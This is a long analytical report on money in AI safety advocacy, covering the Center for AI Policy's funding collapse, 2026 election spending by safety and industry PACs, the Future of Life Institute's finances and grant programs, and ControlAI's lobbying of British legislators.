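Open Philanthropy also told CAIP that it set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organizations, the type that may lobby without limit. It called the work sensitive and said the tax rules made money for it scarce. It added that several groups were doing good work by then and there weren't enough donors for all of them. Longview similarly said that CAIP was doing good work, but that Longview's donors couldn't afford to fund every better opportunity in AI policy.

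Two worries lie behind the high bar. One is that a weak group uses up attention that a better group needs. Green-Lowe has estimated that an average congressional staffer can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. If so, a single half-hour meeting with CAIP could use up all of that time. His former colleague replied that attention is not fixed, because a good meeting makes people want to hear more. He cited Representative Bill Foster, who toured CAIP's demonstrations and later went to other AI safety events. Both could be right, since an interested congressman may come back for more, while a busy staffer who sits through a poor presentation may refuse the next one.

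The other worry is that advocacy can backfire. It can turn AI safety into a cause for one party or help pass a bad law, which would be hard to undo because Congress repeals fewer than one law per two-year session on average. A disappointing research paper, by contrast, usually just wastes money. To avoid making AI safety partisan, CAIP built relationships with offices in both parties. Its former researcher added that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, so keeping careful advocates out would not prevent polarization. He suggested that critics worried about a bad law could ask for an expiry date in the bill. Green-Lowe pointed out that the bill already let officials update its technical thresholds.

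These replies weaken the case for avoiding lobbying altogether, but they don't help a funder decide which lobbyists to trust. If one bad group can harm all the others, it makes sense to check political groups more carefully than research groups. Stricter checks make less sense when funders don't tell applicants what the standard is, and CAIP never learned what standard it had to meet.

A commenter on the May appeal who had worked in government relations suggested another reason for caution. Press coverage, including by Politico, had tied AI safety groups to their donors, which made it riskier for a prominent person to fund work on federal policy. The commenter did not know whether this had influenced anyone's decision about CAIP. Another reader suspected that funders' investments in AI companies were a factor, but was not confident.

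### Researchers judging lobbyists

Green-Lowe put much of the blame on the backgrounds of the people who make grants. In his seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he wrote that most staff at the major funders were academic researchers. He counted about four people with a research background for every political advocate on their grantmaking teams, and found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. He thought researchers would naturally understand and trust other researchers, and he estimated that American AI policy had three researchers for every advocate.

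He proposed that funders hire political experts and publish their scoring systems. For five years he had run grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants could see that providing all the apartments they had promised was worth, say, 8 points. AI safety funders gave him nothing comparable. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those above a threshold, recently 2.9, but each score was one person's overall impression. When he asked for reasons, he mostly got a sentence or two.

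One grantmaker objected that groups would game any published target, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. That would help against obvious cheating, but the effect of lobbying is harder to judge than whether a shelter's beds are clean. Nobody knows how much three edits to failed bills reduce the risk from AI.

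In March 2024, CAIP sent one prospective donor a 15-page estimate of the "microdooms" it would prevent, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A grantmaker who had once suggested that unit to Green-Lowe later concluded that such calculations were too difficult to do properly and that funders mostly had to use their judgment. If funders had published their criteria, CAIP would have known sooner that it was in trouble, though it might still have run out of money.

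Grantmakers' research backgrounds also can't explain the timing. They were much the same kind of people in 2024, when CAIP could raise money in half an hour, as in 2025, when it couldn't. But the competition and CAIP's reputation had changed.

### Groups that did get money

CAIP's competitors had the same legal form. The table shows the main grants on the public record for CAIP and three other 501(c)(4) organizations.

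| Group | Work | Main public grants |
|---|---|---|
| CAIP | Mandatory audits and emergency powers | SFF: $288,000 (2024) |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Bipartisan AI policy in Congress | Open Philanthropy: $3 million over two years |
| Encode | State and federal safety bills, youth organizing | SFF: $50,000 (2024), $516,000 (2025) |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | National security, especially AI chips | SFF: $600,000 (2023), $1,621,000 (2024), $772,000 (2025) |

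Legal form therefore can't explain why CAIP failed and the others survived, though it did shrink the pool of money they competed for. It may also have hurt CAIP in particular, because Open Philanthropy thought CAIP was best at developing policy and educating lawmakers, and remarked that an ordinary charity could do both. CAIP was setting up a sister charity when it ran out of time.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had the clearest advantage in political skill. Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* names Brad Carson, a former congressman, as its president and reports $2.1 million in lobbying. The group helped organize a letter in which 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. But its message was also milder. According to Green-Lowe, it concentrated on measures such as more money for the National Institute of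 Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards, and for public computing power that academics could use to test AI. CAIP supported these bills but thought they would probably pass without its help.

Open Philanthropy backed a group that was both better connected and more moderate than CAIP, so its choice does not show whether competence or message mattered more. Its email to CAIP praised CAIP's policy thinking and did not criticize its demands. This is some evidence that message was not the main reason, although a funder might be too tactful to call a group's demands unrealistic.

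SFF's choices are easier to interpret. In 2025 it recommended large sums for MIRI, which wants far more than audits, so strong demands did not deter its advisers. They also did not consistently prefer Encode to CAIP, which received almost six times as much as Encode in 2024. Encode's grant grew tenfold the next year, and $504,000 of its $516,000 came from the three advisers on the freedom track, who had much more money to direct than the year before. The same track had given CAIP $64,000 and Encode $21,000 in 2024. Encode also received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute around this time.

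So CAIP's timing may have been partly unlucky. It closed months before the Survival and Flourishing Fund could pay out its largest round in these years, which included about $1.8 million for Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project. CAIP could hardly have counted on money from that round, because SFF had warned that it would restrict its funding of 501(c)(4) organizations.

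Doubts about CAIP's competence still seem the best single explanation for the refusals, since funders mentioned them most often and CAIP's own staff partly agreed. But that gives a pause group little reassurance, because CAIP had softened its demands to keep Congress listening and funders still held it to a higher standard than they would a research group. The former researcher thought its closure left nobody lobbying for strong federal legislation while speaking plainly about catastrophe. Several people told him they would welcome a second attempt.

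### Election money in 2026

The next big increase in political money came largely from people who did not need a grantmaker's approval. It went into the November 2026 midterm elections, much of it through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*), enough to have kept CAIP going for 30 years.

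Leading the Future, a super PAC that set out to discourage AI regulation, prompted much of this giving. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because of the super PAC's early fundraising. In 2024 he had watched crypto companies' money shape what most candidates said about crypto rules, and he didn't want the same to happen with AI. Other donors included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research.

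| Group | Side | Money reported by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | Safety | $11.7 million raised by its super PAC and 501(c)(4) together |
| Tomorrow Together | Safety | $4 million in spending announced |
| Public First | Safety | $3 million in its latest gift to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener |
| Leading the Future | Industry | $28.4 million spent |

Most of these figures come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It was published in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the account isn't neutral. Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Leading the Future and its affiliates had over $20 million left. Together with what the group had spent, that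 is less than half of the $100 million it was supposed to have at the start.

The $48 million includes gifts from individuals, while the $28.4 million covers only Leading the Future, so the safety side may not have outspent the whole industry. "Safety" is also a broad label here, since it includes Public First, which is backed by Anthropic, one of the companies that a pause would stop.

Very little of this money was tied to restraining AI development. The donors who spoke to Curi worried mainly that industry spending would scare candidates into silence, and cared less about specific policies. Eliosoff gave to members of both parties who seemed willing to take AI risks seriously and able to pass regulation. Wiener, who received help from Public First, wrote SB 1047 and a later California safety bill, which would both let development continue under rules. Shaunna Thomas, director of Guardrails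 Alliance, hoped that candidates who took industry money and opposed "real regulation" would lose. Some Democrats complained that her group, by opposing members of their party, could help elect Republicans who would regulate less.

The industry's spending did not always advance the policies it was meant to advance. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had worked on a state AI safety bill. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a cosponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

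At least one major candidate did call for a ban. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, proposed outlawing superintelligent AI and AI systems that improve themselves. Curi does not mention any safety group spending money on his race, and neither do Hashim and Irwin.

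## The Future of Life Institute: from open letter to funding a movement

When the Center for AI Policy ran out of money in May 2025, it was waiting for a decision that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) expected to make in June. FLI was then choosing recipients for a new program of up to $5 million to organize the public around AI, and the Center was probably hoping for a grant from it. FLI was an unusual funder because it had called for a pause itself, and because the donor who gave it most of its money had no say in how it was used.

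### Where the money came from

FLI was small for its first seven years. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists five people who founded it in 2014: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes Tallinn's money. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes Open Philanthropy's support for FLI's first round of research grants, most of which Elon Musk paid for. Open Philanthropy then gave FLI between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020, and its *Future of Life Institute* page lists no later grants.

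A year later FLI no longer needed that support. Vitalik Buterin split his remaining Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort for India. He expected FLI to get far less from the gift, because so few people traded the token that a large sale could have sharply lowered its price. FLI ended up with around $500 million, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*.

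The tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* roughly support that figure. FLI recorded $670.5 million in contributions for 2021. Almost all of it must have been Buterin's gift, because FLI had taken in less than $500,000 the year before. FLI lost $123.6 million on assets it sold in 2021, which leaves about $547 million. It lost another $90 million on sales in 2022. If the assets sold that year were also all cryptocurrency, the gift brought in about $457 million. FLI therefore realized 18 to 32 percent less than the gift's value on paper. Even $457 million is more than Open Philanthropy had granted to the whole field of AI safety by 2023.

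### Why FLI looks poor on paper

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had net assets of $537 million at the end of 2021 and $11.6 million a year later. Falling markets account for about $150 million of the drop. Most of the rest went to grants, which totaled $372.7 million in 2022, according to FLI's *2023 financial statement*.

Very little of that went to outside groups. The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt counted $368 million in transfers that December to three bodies governed by Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn, according to Blockchain News' *Future of Life Institute's $368 Million Fund Allocation*. One of the three appears to be the Lightcone Foundation. In 2022, its first year, the foundation received $162.6 million from related organizations and ended the year with $147.7 million, according to its tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes tax filings. Its only grant that year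 was $10 million to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and it told the tax authorities that it closely advised the fund on how to spend the money.

These affiliates explain a discrepancy in FLI's reported income for 2024. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* show $21.1 million in donor contributions that year, while an older copy of its *Finances* page put income from individual and new donors at $85,000. Of the contributions in the audited statements, $21.05 million arrived as investments, leaving $86,620, which nearly matches the figure on the *Finances* page. FLI wrote that its endowment had covered the gap, but FLI itself started the year with only $1.2 million. The endowment must therefore be held elsewhere, almost certainly in an affiliate, and FLI's accounts record money drawn from it as donations.

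Charities often keep an endowment in a separate body, and nothing here suggests wrongdoing. But someone who read only FLI's own 2024 return would see a charity with $5 million in net assets that depended on one or more generous donors. The return shows no FLI salary for Tegmark, the institute's president, because a related organization paid him $457,840. FLI tells grant applicants that it may pay them through "one of its donor advised funds", so its own return may not list every grant it decides on.

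### Two years between the letter and the money

In its open letter of March 2023, FLI asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Longterm Wiki counts more than 33,000 signatures, but no company paused.

The letter made FLI the best-known advocate of a pause, but its budget barely changed for two years.

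| FLI spending, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Media and marketing | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Staff | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

The 2025 column comes from the current version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page. FLI's grants fell in 2024, the year PauseAI US nearly had to lay off its staff.

Research still took up much of the grantmaking in those years. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) highlights its support for AI safety research and an expanded fellowship program named after Buterin. In September 2024, FLI gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for an 18-month study of how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity and other global risks (*FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*, 2024). That was ten times what PauseAI US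 was trying to raise two months later. Another program paid 16 researchers $15,000 each, some of them to design global institutions for governing AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI announces 16 grants for problem-solving AI*.

FLI was already trying to persuade the public before 2025. It says on its *Our work* page that its two short films about autonomous weapons have had more than 75 million views. In 2025 it worked on a larger scale and began paying other people to organize.

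Buterin has distanced himself from the change. He said that FLI won him over in 2021 with a plan to address biological, nuclear and AI risks, promote peace and improve public reasoning, but had since moved to cultural and political action. According to CryptoPotato's report of his account, FLI justified the move by saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, had changed the situation since 2021. His description of a move to cultural and political action fits FLI in 2025 much better than in 2023, although the study of nuclear and biological risks closely resembles the plan he remembered.

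Buterin's objection had no practical effect, because he had given the money unconditionally. Unlike Dustin Moskovitz, who kept a say over Open Philanthropy's grants, he could not avoid funding work he might regret. This is a large part of why so much money was available to pause groups.

### What FLI wanted to pay for

The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* describes the 2025 program and the theory behind it. FLI thought many lawmakers understood the risks intellectually but didn't believe many of their constituents were worried, and so felt little pressure to act, especially with technology companies lobbying them. Polls showed the public was in fact worried. FLI blamed the gap on a lack of grassroots education and organization. It wanted to fund both organizing the general public and engaging groups such as unions, professions and religious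 communities.

This theory depends on lawmakers underestimating public concern, and FLI offered no evidence that they do. Lawmakers might know that voters are worried but ignore it because few people vote on the issue. In that case, another poll or awareness campaign would change little. Organizing could still work, because people who turn up at a legislator's office have shown that they care enough to act. FLI's preference for organizers over pure publicity therefore makes sense whether or not lawmakers underestimate public concern.

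FLI hoped for a movement that politicians could not ignore. It strongly preferred projects run by professional organizers who could apply lessons from earlier campaigns. It also listed "large-scale protests around imminent AI threats and lawmaker inaction" among the things it might fund, as long as applicants had clear plans, timelines and reasons to expect success.

The terms were otherwise fairly conventional:

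- Grants would mostly be between $100,000 and $500,000, for up to three years. FLI would commit only the first year's money and pay the rest if it was satisfied with progress.
- Applicants had to be nonprofits or academic institutions, or find a fiscal sponsor.
- Outside experts would review the proposals confidentially.
- Overhead could be at most 15 percent.
- FLI was unlikely to fund general support for an existing organization, anything overly partisan, or projects that dismissed the risks of very powerful AI.

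Applicants first submitted three statements of 200 words each, due on February 4, 2025. Those who advanced had until March 17 to write up to eight pages, and FLI planned to decide in June. A small group could manage the writing, but it would need enough money to last at least four months while it waited. The ban on general support mattered less for groups whose main expense was salaries, because FLI was willing to pay for organizers.

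The requirement to take the risks seriously meant that FLI was paying people who already shared its basic worry, or could at least work with it, to persuade others. It was not paying neutral parties to find out what unions or churches thought.

### The 14 projects

FLI funded 14 projects, which the table sorts by audience. The table is based on FLI's one-sentence summaries and, for several of the names, on a copy of the program in Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, so the demands it lists are approximate.

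| Audience | Recipient, where known | Work | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | PauseAI US ($200,000) | Awareness and community engagement | Pause |
| General public | Probably PauseAI | Making an international moratorium on larger AI systems seem normal | Pause |
| General public | – | Awareness of strategic risks from superhuman AI | None stated |
| Unions | Blueprint for Free Speech | Mobilizing unions in Germany and Greece | Protection from misuse of AI |
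| Unions | Probably AI Objectives Institute | Work with unions through its Talk to the City platform | None stated |
| Creative workers | National Association of Voice Actors | Global summit on AI and the creative economy | Keep people at the center of art |
| Parents | – | "Building Parent Power for AI Safety" | Action by legislators and companies |
| Religious groups | Institute for Security and Technology | Teaching materials, with the group AI and Faith | None stated |
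| Religious groups | Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI | Finding out how Buddhists could contribute to AI safety | None stated |
| Youth | Young People's Alliance Education Fund | Bipartisan policy framework and coalition | Regulation |
| Students and workers | – | Training people to build organizing networks | None stated |
| State policy | Economic Security Project | Coalition in Sacramento against Big Tech's dominance | Regulation |
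| Companies | – | AI Corporate Accountability Hub | Corporate accountability |
| Governments | INHR | Talks among the US, China and the EU | Military AI safety policy |

The $200,000 for PauseAI US comes from FLI's page for that grant. The identification of PauseAI is an inference. The description fits, and PauseAI's donor list shows €422,961. At the September 2025 exchange rate, that was almost exactly $500,000, the program's maximum grant. If the inference is right, the two pause groups received about $700,000, or at least 14 percent of a program that could spend no more than $5 million. That is about three times the share that pause and ban groups received in SFF's 2025 round.

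Six of the other twelve projects aimed for rules or protections of some sort, and six aimed mainly to inform people, bring them together or teach them to organize. Their recipients often already had the ties that FLI was looking for. Blueprint for Free Speech, a whistleblowing organization, had already worked with the German union Ver.di on a European directive protecting whistleblowers. It saw a direct connection with AI, because employees who object to how their company uses AI also need legal protection.

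The Buddhist project had closer links to the AI safety world. Its founder, Chris Scammell, had just been chief operating officer of Conjecture, the startup that ControlAI came from. In *The Buddhism & AI Initiative*, Scammell said he wanted to get Buddhism "up to speed" on AI as a stakeholder group. His colleagues included a Buddhist chaplain and a former administrator at a Buddhist-inspired university. Another colleague, according to Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* (2025), had been a digital strategist for an institute associated with the Dalai Lama. Their interests ranged from AI policy to technology for spiritual awakening. The Institute for Security and Technology's project also aimed to reach believers, but through teaching materials for religious leaders. In *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI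 Initiative*, the institute stressed the trust that millions of people place in those leaders.

Projects like these could help FLI's cause by recruiting people who come to want a pause, or by getting politicians to hear about AI from many groups, which would make strong laws of any kind easier to pass. The second seems much more likely. A parents' group that meets a legislator will probably ask for protections for children who use chatbots, rather than a ban on superintelligence.

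AlgorithmWatch, a European civil society group, objects to this kind of money for a different reason. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that treating superintelligence as humanity's destiny gives it priority over questions such as democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability. The 14 projects partly answer this objection, since one is explicitly about corporate accountability and others deal with jobs and children. The objection would still apply if FLI stopped funding these subjects once they no longer helped its main cause, and the first year of grants can't show whether it will.

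The engagement program was at most about 19 percent of FLI's grants in 2025. The two pause groups' $700,000 would be under 3 percent if FLI paid it all that year. Other grants that FLI awarded in 2025, outside this competition, were larger:

- $1.95 million in general support for an association that promotes research and policy on safe and ethical AI (Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026))
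- $550,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, which works on marriage and child well-being, for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" (Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026))

The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page also lists a faith-based initiative in Utah, a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy, and film and journalism projects. Although FLI was PauseAI's most important funder, PauseAI was a minor part of FLI's grantmaking.

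### FLI's own campaigns

In October 2025, FLI's statement on superintelligence called for an open-ended prohibition instead of a six-month pause. Its first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. By April 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, according to FLI's *Cause areas* page, about four times as many as the pause letter. Signing takes a minute, so the total is weak evidence of how many people would do anything more. The range of names is better evidence of support, because Bannon and Rice agree on very little else and each had some reputation to lose.

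FLI then launched Protect What's Human, which it describes as a "pro-human movement for commonsense regulation," with a national advertising campaign in the United States. Regulation is a milder demand than prohibition, and FLI was making it to its widest audience. The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026, with support from organizations and public figures in both parties. In its summary of the declaration, FLI emphasizes the replacement of workers, the concentration of power, and human dignity and liberty.

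The cost of these campaigns is hard to determine because FLI reports its spending by type, not by campaign. It spent $5.8 million on all media and outreach in 2025. That is an upper limit for advertising that year, though some or all of the Protect What's Human advertisements may have run later. Another $6.5 million went to contractors and professional fees, which could include campaign work. FLI publicly offered more than $100,000 in prizes for creative work based on *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre's essay on why and how to prevent AGI and superintelligence, and five $10,000 prizes for material explaining superintelligence.

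The $5.8 million alone is nearly 20 times what PauseAI US planned to spend in a year, but less than a quarter of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2024.

In 2026 FLI moved further into everyday politics. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI. According to its newsletter, FLI also started a hub for lawsuits over AI and, by October, had held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Work on child safety and lawsuits brings in allies who might never march for a pause, and it gives FLI something practical to do while the prohibition it wants remains far off.

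### One body in three roles

FLI now runs campaigns, builds coalitions and pays some of the groups that might join them. One advantage is that it can introduce a union to a group of pastors, pay both to organize and invite them to Washington, all without waiting for another funder.

Grantees risk becoming dependent on FLI. FLI supplied most of the Dutch PauseAI foundation's money, and the 2025 program guaranteed funding for only one year at a time. A group funded this way would hesitate to criticize FLI in public or take a position that FLI disliked, even without pressure from FLI.

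If one foundation paid a youth group, a religious project and a family institute, they are less independent than they look. A legislator who hears a similar message from all three would still reasonably take it as a sign of broad concern. The Institute for Family Studies project uses FLI's term "pro-human". Joseph Gordon-Levitt was an early signatory of the superintelligence statement, and in the same year FLI supported HitRecord, a media company he founded.

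There is no public evidence that FLI made a grant conditional on signing the statement, and most signatories had no apparent financial tie to FLI. It also looked for groups that already had members and a record. Parents and voice actors had their own reasons to worry about AI. But a foundation can still change which opinions a legislator hears by funding people to promote views they already hold. FLI could make the coalitions much easier to judge by marking its grantees on every list of supporters.

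The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published more about whether its donors control it than about its own influence over the groups it funds. Its finances page says that its own teams develop its positions, that its directors make sure these fit its mission, and that Buterin has no formal or informal role. It accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build AGI, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. FLI has outside reviewers for grant proposals and says it has no editorial control over one journalism project, but neither measure protects a grantee whose renewal depends on FLI's satisfaction.

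Tallinn's role is the hardest to reconcile with FLI's account of its independence. He has donated to FLI in the past and sits on its board. An older version of the finances page said donors did not influence FLI's positions "with the exception of" Tallinn. The current version says he is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. The new wording is more precise about his power, but he had the same board seat under both versions. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, and FLI's rule against money from AI companies doesn't mention their shareholders.

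His position makes pause groups' funding less diverse than a list of donors suggests. Lightspeed and SFF distributed mainly his money, and he helps govern FLI, so a group with grants from all three has three funders connected to one man. The three funders' procedures differ, and SFF's advisers can disagree with him. But FLI has no changing panel like SFF's at the top. Its 2024 tax return lists as directors the same five people who founded it ten years earlier, two of whom are married to each other.

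## ControlAI and MIRI: paying for public persuasion

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could start campaigning without asking a funder because Buterin's gift came with no conditions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had similar freedom on a smaller scale. It paid for its later public warnings about superintelligence with savings from donations it had received while doing technical research. ControlAI started in 2023 with no savings and built its campaign around British politicians, using money from donors it mostly does not name.

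### ControlAI's origins and money

ControlAI came out of Conjecture, a London AI safety research startup that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded. Conjecture's launch announcement, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, names venture capital backers including the payments entrepreneurs Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX. There is no public sign that their money reached ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti set up as a separate nonprofit in October 2023. Leahy advised ControlAI. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was ending and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director, according to Wikiwand's *Connor Leahy*.

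ControlAI ran three campaigns in about its first nine months, including one against deepfakes, and hired a blimp to fly over the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

ControlAI does not seem to have published a budget or a list of donors. City AM's December 2025 article *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn as a backer but gives no amount. ControlAI is not among the recipients in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, so Tallinn probably supported it some other way. If he made that decision himself, he was more willing to fund efforts to restrain AI than his other personal grants suggest.

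*$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence), ControlAI's 2026 appeal to donors, allows a rough estimate of the group's budget. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. It put its reach at about 200 million views, paid and unpaid, and took $9 per thousand views as a typical price for YouTube advertising. If it had paid that price for every view, the advertising would have cost $1.8 million. Fifteen salaries at an assumed $120,000 each would add another $1.8 million. In the discussion below the appeal, one of its writers also said ControlAI could grow about a hundredfold, apparently referring to the appeal's $500 million scenario. If so, its current budget would be around $5 million. ControlAI therefore probably spent between $2 million and $5 million a year, but there isn't enough information to separate 2024 from 2025.

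### From a cold email to a signature

Late in 2024, ControlAI began writing to members of both houses of Parliament to ask for meetings, though it had no contacts there. At each meeting, an adviser explains why superintelligence might cause human extinction and asks the politician to sign a public statement. ControlAI later asks signatories to speak publicly about this risk and to act in Parliament. It counts how many politicians reach each stage, as a company tracks potential customers, and thinks a recent graduate can learn to increase these numbers.

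Ben and Severin reported in 2025 that ControlAI had met 70 politicians and that 31 of them, or 44 percent, had signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reported 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, from more than 160 meetings. lgonza co-wrote it with another member of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded. The two writers disclosed this conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft. Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 125 in late July.

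Of the 125 legislators, 93 sat in Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament. The Westminster group was split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so it included about 46 MPs, or 7 percent of the House of Commons.

lgonza gives a success rate of 48.5 percent for meetings with politicians who had not already signed. If all 160 meetings were of that kind, they produced about 78 signatures. Some 47 people, more than a third of the total, must then have signed by email or before their meeting began. Some probably signed because colleagues had, which is what ControlAI hoped would happen as the list grew.

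About three full-time advisers did the British work over 16 months. That is four years of one person's time, or roughly seven working days for each supporter. If an adviser costs £100,000 a year with overheads, the cost per supporter is £3,200:

- 3 advisers × 16 months = 4 years of work
- 4 × £100,000 = £400,000
- £400,000 ÷ 125 supporters = £3,200

This is a low estimate because it leaves out managers, researchers and publicity. Counting all 12 staff toward the British campaign raises the figure to £12,800, excluding advertising. That is too high, because some of them worked on other countries. Even the higher figure is cheap for a politician's public support, if that support is worth much.

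### What the politicians agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. It does not ask for a ban, and MPs from the governing party who signed it were asking the government to do something it had already promised. Ben and Severin described the first 31 signatories as standing against the development of superintelligence, but an MP could sign while supporting only a law on safety testing.

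lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight British campaigns and judged it one of the fastest. The closest match was Zero Hour, a small group promoting a climate and nature bill, which won over about 45 parliamentarians a year against ControlAI's 94. ControlAI also had the harder subject, since Parliament had already accepted the need to act on climate change when Zero Hour began. But Zero Hour asked for support for a specific bill, while ControlAI asked for regulation that signatories could imagine as strict or mild. lgonza and the co-author rated the two requests as equally demanding, which seems generous to ControlAI.

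ControlAI recognized that signatures were not enough and began counting politicians' public declarations too. A speech, article or interview counts only if ControlAI briefed the politician first and the politician mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence. ControlAI had counted 21 in Britain when it published the appeal. It had also prompted two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored the amendment.

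That September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would make breaking the ban a crime, restrict earlier steps toward superintelligence and require the government to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

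If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the earlier statement, about three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters went on to endorse a ban. Some signatories may have been new, but compared with the statement, the letter is still much stronger evidence that ControlAI had changed what politicians were prepared to demand. It suggests that starting with a mild request worked.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament rarely passes private members' bills like this one without government support, because they get little debating time. ControlAI had focused on backbenchers rather than ministers, on whom AI companies concentrated. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. This difference helps explain how a campaign can gain more than a hundred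 supporters in legislatures and still have little effect on government policy, although meeting a minister doesn't prove influence.

### Videos, advertising and a request for $50 million

ControlAI has also paid to reach the public. *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026) lists 14 videos made with online creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them. The creators include the science communicator Hank Green and the channel Rational Animations. ControlAI paid for some of the collaborations and got others free, but it doesn't say which, so the cost per viewer can't be calculated. The audience could be far smaller than 20 million, because many subscribers don't watch a given video and some follow several of the channels.

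People who see its material can use an online tool to write to their representatives. More than 30,000 have done so, sending over 200,000 messages, mostly in the United States. In Britain, over 10,000 emails had won the support of an estimated 5 to 10 politicians by May 2026, at least 1,000 emails for each, so most of the politicians who became supporters there did so because of the briefings.

ControlAI believes both methods would work on a much larger scale. In its appeal, it asked for about $50 million a year, at least ten times its likely budget. About $16 million would go to advertising. The money would also pay for about 18 people to brief the US Congress and for campaigns like the British one in every other G7 country. ControlAI estimated that this budget would give it a 10 percent chance of winning an international ban within a few years, and that $500 million a year would raise the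 chance to 30 percent. By those estimates, each percentage point would cost $5 million a year for the first $50 million and $22.5 million a year for the next $450 million.

Readers objected to the numbers, which came mostly from "gut feeling," according to a footnote. One of the writers explained that two people had independently guessed similar numbers. He had started by multiplying the chances of passing each obstacle, but stopped because every added obstacle lowers the result. This is a real problem with such estimates, but two colleagues with the same plan are likely to be similarly optimistic. Several readers asked for a record of accurate forecasts, or at least a less confident title, and ControlAI changed the title.

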